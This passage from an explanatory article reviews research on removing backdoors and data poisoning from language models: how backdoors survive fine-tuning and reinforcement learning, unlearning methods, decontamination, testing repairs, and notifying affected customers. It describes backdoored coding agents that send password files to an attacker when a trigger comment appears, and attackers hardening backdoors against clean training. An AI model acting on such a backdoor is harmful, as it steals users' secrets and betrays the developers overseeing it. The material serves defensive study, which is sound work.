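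This is good evidence that ordinary safety training does not make a model clean. But it does not show that further training always fails, and later experiments had mixed results. In a small test by Souly and colleagues, training Pythia on examples that nearly contradicted a backdoor removed almost all of it.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a more realistic test in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They planted a backdoor in three open Qwen models that fix software problems, so that the models issued a command to send a file of passwords and keys to an attacker when a certain comment appeared in the code. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 steps of fine-tuning on clean examples followed by reinforcement learning.

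They also tested a version in which the attacker had adjusted the backdoor before release to better withstand this training. The attacker knew what kind of work the model would do but did not have the developer's data.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Adjusted backdoor after fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
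| 7 billion weights | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion weights | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, which had worked on every test prompt before the clean training. Reinforcement learning had almost no further effect, perhaps because the trigger never appeared during it, so the model was not penalised for responding to the trigger. In another test, the backdoor success rate in the largest model rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, but each test used only 100 prompts, so chance could explain the rise.

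The result for the largest model is also less alarming than it looks, because a developer who compared the model's benchmark score with the advertised one would have noticed a problem before starting to train it. The clean version solved 33.7% of the tasks in a standard programming benchmark, while the version with the ordinary backdoor solved only 6.7%.

Some kinds of clean training are worse than others at removing a backdoor. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that methods designed to stop a model forgetting old skills can preserve its backdoors too.

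A defender who does not know a backdoor's trigger can do better than ordinary fine-tuning. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried to remove an unknown backdoor from Qwen3-8B by first teaching the model a second backdoor with a trigger they chose. They then trained it to behave normally when that trigger appeared, hoping that the original backdoor would disappear as well.

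Across 115 experiments, the first step alone removed about 56% of the original backdoors. Some of the others remained, unchanged or weakened, and in some cases the attacker's trigger began to set off the defender's backdoor. The second step removed almost all the remaining original backdoors. In one version, the model learned to carry on with the user's task, and the original backdoor's success rate fell below 5% in 21 of 22 runs. In another, the model learned to point out the trigger and refuse the harmful action, which worked in 14 of 18 runs.

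Backdoors were harder to remove when a model contained several. With two to four planted together, the first step removed only about 36% of them, but after the second step, 19 of 21 results were below 5%.

These are the most encouraging results for a developer who has no clean checkpoint. However, the backdoors were ordinary, and an attacker could adjust a backdoor to resist this treatment, as Zhan and colleagues did to resist normal fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues could measure their success because they knew the original triggers. A real developer wouldn't know them, and would see a model that behaved normally both before and after the treatment.

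### Unlearning chosen examples

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step on the bad examples, so that the model gets worse at predicting them. Used alone, it can damage everything else the model knows. One common variation adjusts the weights to reduce:

*β* × (average loss on the other data) − (1 − *β*) × (average loss on the bad data)

A value of *β* near 1 protects the model's normal abilities, and a value near 0 puts more effort into forgetting.

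Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested seven unlearning methods under generous conditions, giving each one every poisoned example and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. They tried to repair an image classifier and a version of GPT-2 with 355 million weights, trained to judge film reviews. One attack made GPT-2 give the attacker's answer for reviews that mentioned Disney.

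None of the methods removed every kind of poison. Gradient ascent partly removed a targeted attack from the image classifier, but the classifier's accuracy dropped by well over 10 percentage points. Gradient ascent worked less well on GPT-2. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that poisoned examples change a model more than the same number of clean ones, and that reversing the change therefore takes more steps than the methods were allowed. They tested this explanation on much simpler models.

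The methods did better against poison meant to cause general damage. When 2.5% of the training images were poisoned, the classifier's accuracy fell to 69.6%. Further training on the clean images raised it to 86.7%, while a new classifier trained from scratch with the same amount of computation reached 89.2%. Unlearning therefore had no advantage over retraining for this small model, but it might still be worthwhile for a large language model, which would be much less capable if its developer stopped after a tenth of its training.

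Selective synaptic dampening can work when the developer has found only a few bad examples. It shrinks the weights that are disproportionately important for the known bad examples compared with the rest of the data. In Goel and colleagues' tests, it removed the white-patch backdoor with only 10% of the poisoned images identified. But it reduced overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 9 percentage points and did not undo the effect of the swapped cat and dog labels.

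Goel and colleagues found a likely reason for the difference. The backdoor depended heavily on a small number of weights, while the confusion between cats and dogs was spread more evenly through the model. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) later improved the method and cut its average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. These experiments used image models, as did *MUBox* (2025), which found that the success of unlearning varied significantly with the type of poisoning and the settings.

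### Is full retraining the only cure?

Removing a backdoor does not always require full retraining, although people sometimes claim it does. A developer with a verified checkpoint can return to it and repeat only part of the run. Huang and colleagues removed most of their backdoors from a model without a clean checkpoint or the original trigger. Full retraining can also fail, as Goel and colleagues showed when they retrained on data that still contained some of the poison.

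A developer who has no trustworthy checkpoint and does not know the trigger has no practical way to prove that a large language model is free of backdoors. Methods that provably remove a backdoor without finding it apply only to much simpler models. Whether a cheap repair such as further training is good enough therefore depends on what the model is for. It might be reasonable for a model that suggests recipes, but a developer whose model writes software for banks has much more reason to pay for a rollback.

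### Testing the repair

If investigators know the trigger, they can test the repaired model on prompts that contain it, but a clean result on a small test is weak evidence. If the model misbehaves on none of *n* independent prompts, the developer can be about 95% confident only that its true rate of misbehaviour on such prompts is below roughly 3/*n*. After a hundred clean answers, the backdoor could still work up to about 3% of the time.

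Even a backdoor with a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who can keep trying. In one of Zhan and colleagues' models, the backdoor worked on 7% of attempts after fine-tuning. At that rate, an attacker with 32 independent attempts has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once.

Investigators who do not know the trigger have to repeat the scans and audits they would use on any suspect model. They should include prompts that resemble the contaminated data, because Dubiński and colleagues' repaired models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt looked like code. Running the same tests on the contaminated checkpoint also helps, because if a scan cannot find the problem there, a clean result on the repaired model is little evidence that the repair worked.

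A repaired model may still remember part of the trigger even when it behaves normally. Huang and colleagues examined the internal layers of one such model and found traces of the original trigger in some of them. It is unclear whether later training could revive the backdoor, so a sensible developer would retest the model after each update.

### Derived models and customers

Repairing a model does not repair the models made from it. Fine-tuned versions, merged models and compressed copies may have inherited the corruption, and the safest remedy is to remake each one from the repaired model. If another company did the fine-tuning, it will have to repeat that work. For example, Zhan and colleagues note that the programming company Cursor built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, an open model, with further pre-training, a short fine-tuning phase and large-scale reinforcement learning. Nothing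 suggests that Kimi K2.5 was tampered with, but if it had been, all of Cursor's later training would be in doubt.

A model trained on a contaminated model's outputs needs separate treatment, because it may have learned the bad behaviour even if the two share no weights. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker poisoned a teacher model's inputs, and a student trained on the teacher's outputs learned to steal data. Removing the visibly bad outputs may not be enough, because a student can also pick up a teacher's traits from outputs that look harmless, which is called subliminal learning. The developer should discard everything the contaminated model wrote for training and check any data it filtered or scored. The developer can then restore the student to a checkpoint from before it was trained on that material.

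The affected outputs may also include software already in use. In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, after a coding agent is found to be corrupted, companies suspect every system they updated during the previous nine months. They rewrite years of software because they cannot tell safe code from unsafe code. This is close to a worst case. Companies that had recorded which code the agent wrote, and knew what triggered its bad behaviour, could review much less code.

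The developer needs to reach everyone who might still be relying on the model. That includes people who downloaded the weights and companies that built products on the model, whose customers the developer may not know. Others may have acted on the model's answers. Legal 500 notes that a poisoned model could make flawed decisions about thousands of people without exposing any records about them.

The law may not specify which of these people to tell. According to Legal 500, one incident in the United States could involve state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission, financial and health regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission, each with different rules about what counts as serious. Contracts can cover some of what the law leaves out, and Legal 500 advises companies to check that their agreements with AI suppliers cover tampering and require the supplier to help with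 an investigation.

A useful notice would give the hashes of the affected files, the dates when they were available, the kinds of task that may have gone wrong and the version to use instead. Including the trigger would help customers search their records for attacks, but it would also let anyone exploit the copies still in use. The developer could first share the trigger privately with customers who need to do that search, then publish it once most customers have replaced the model.
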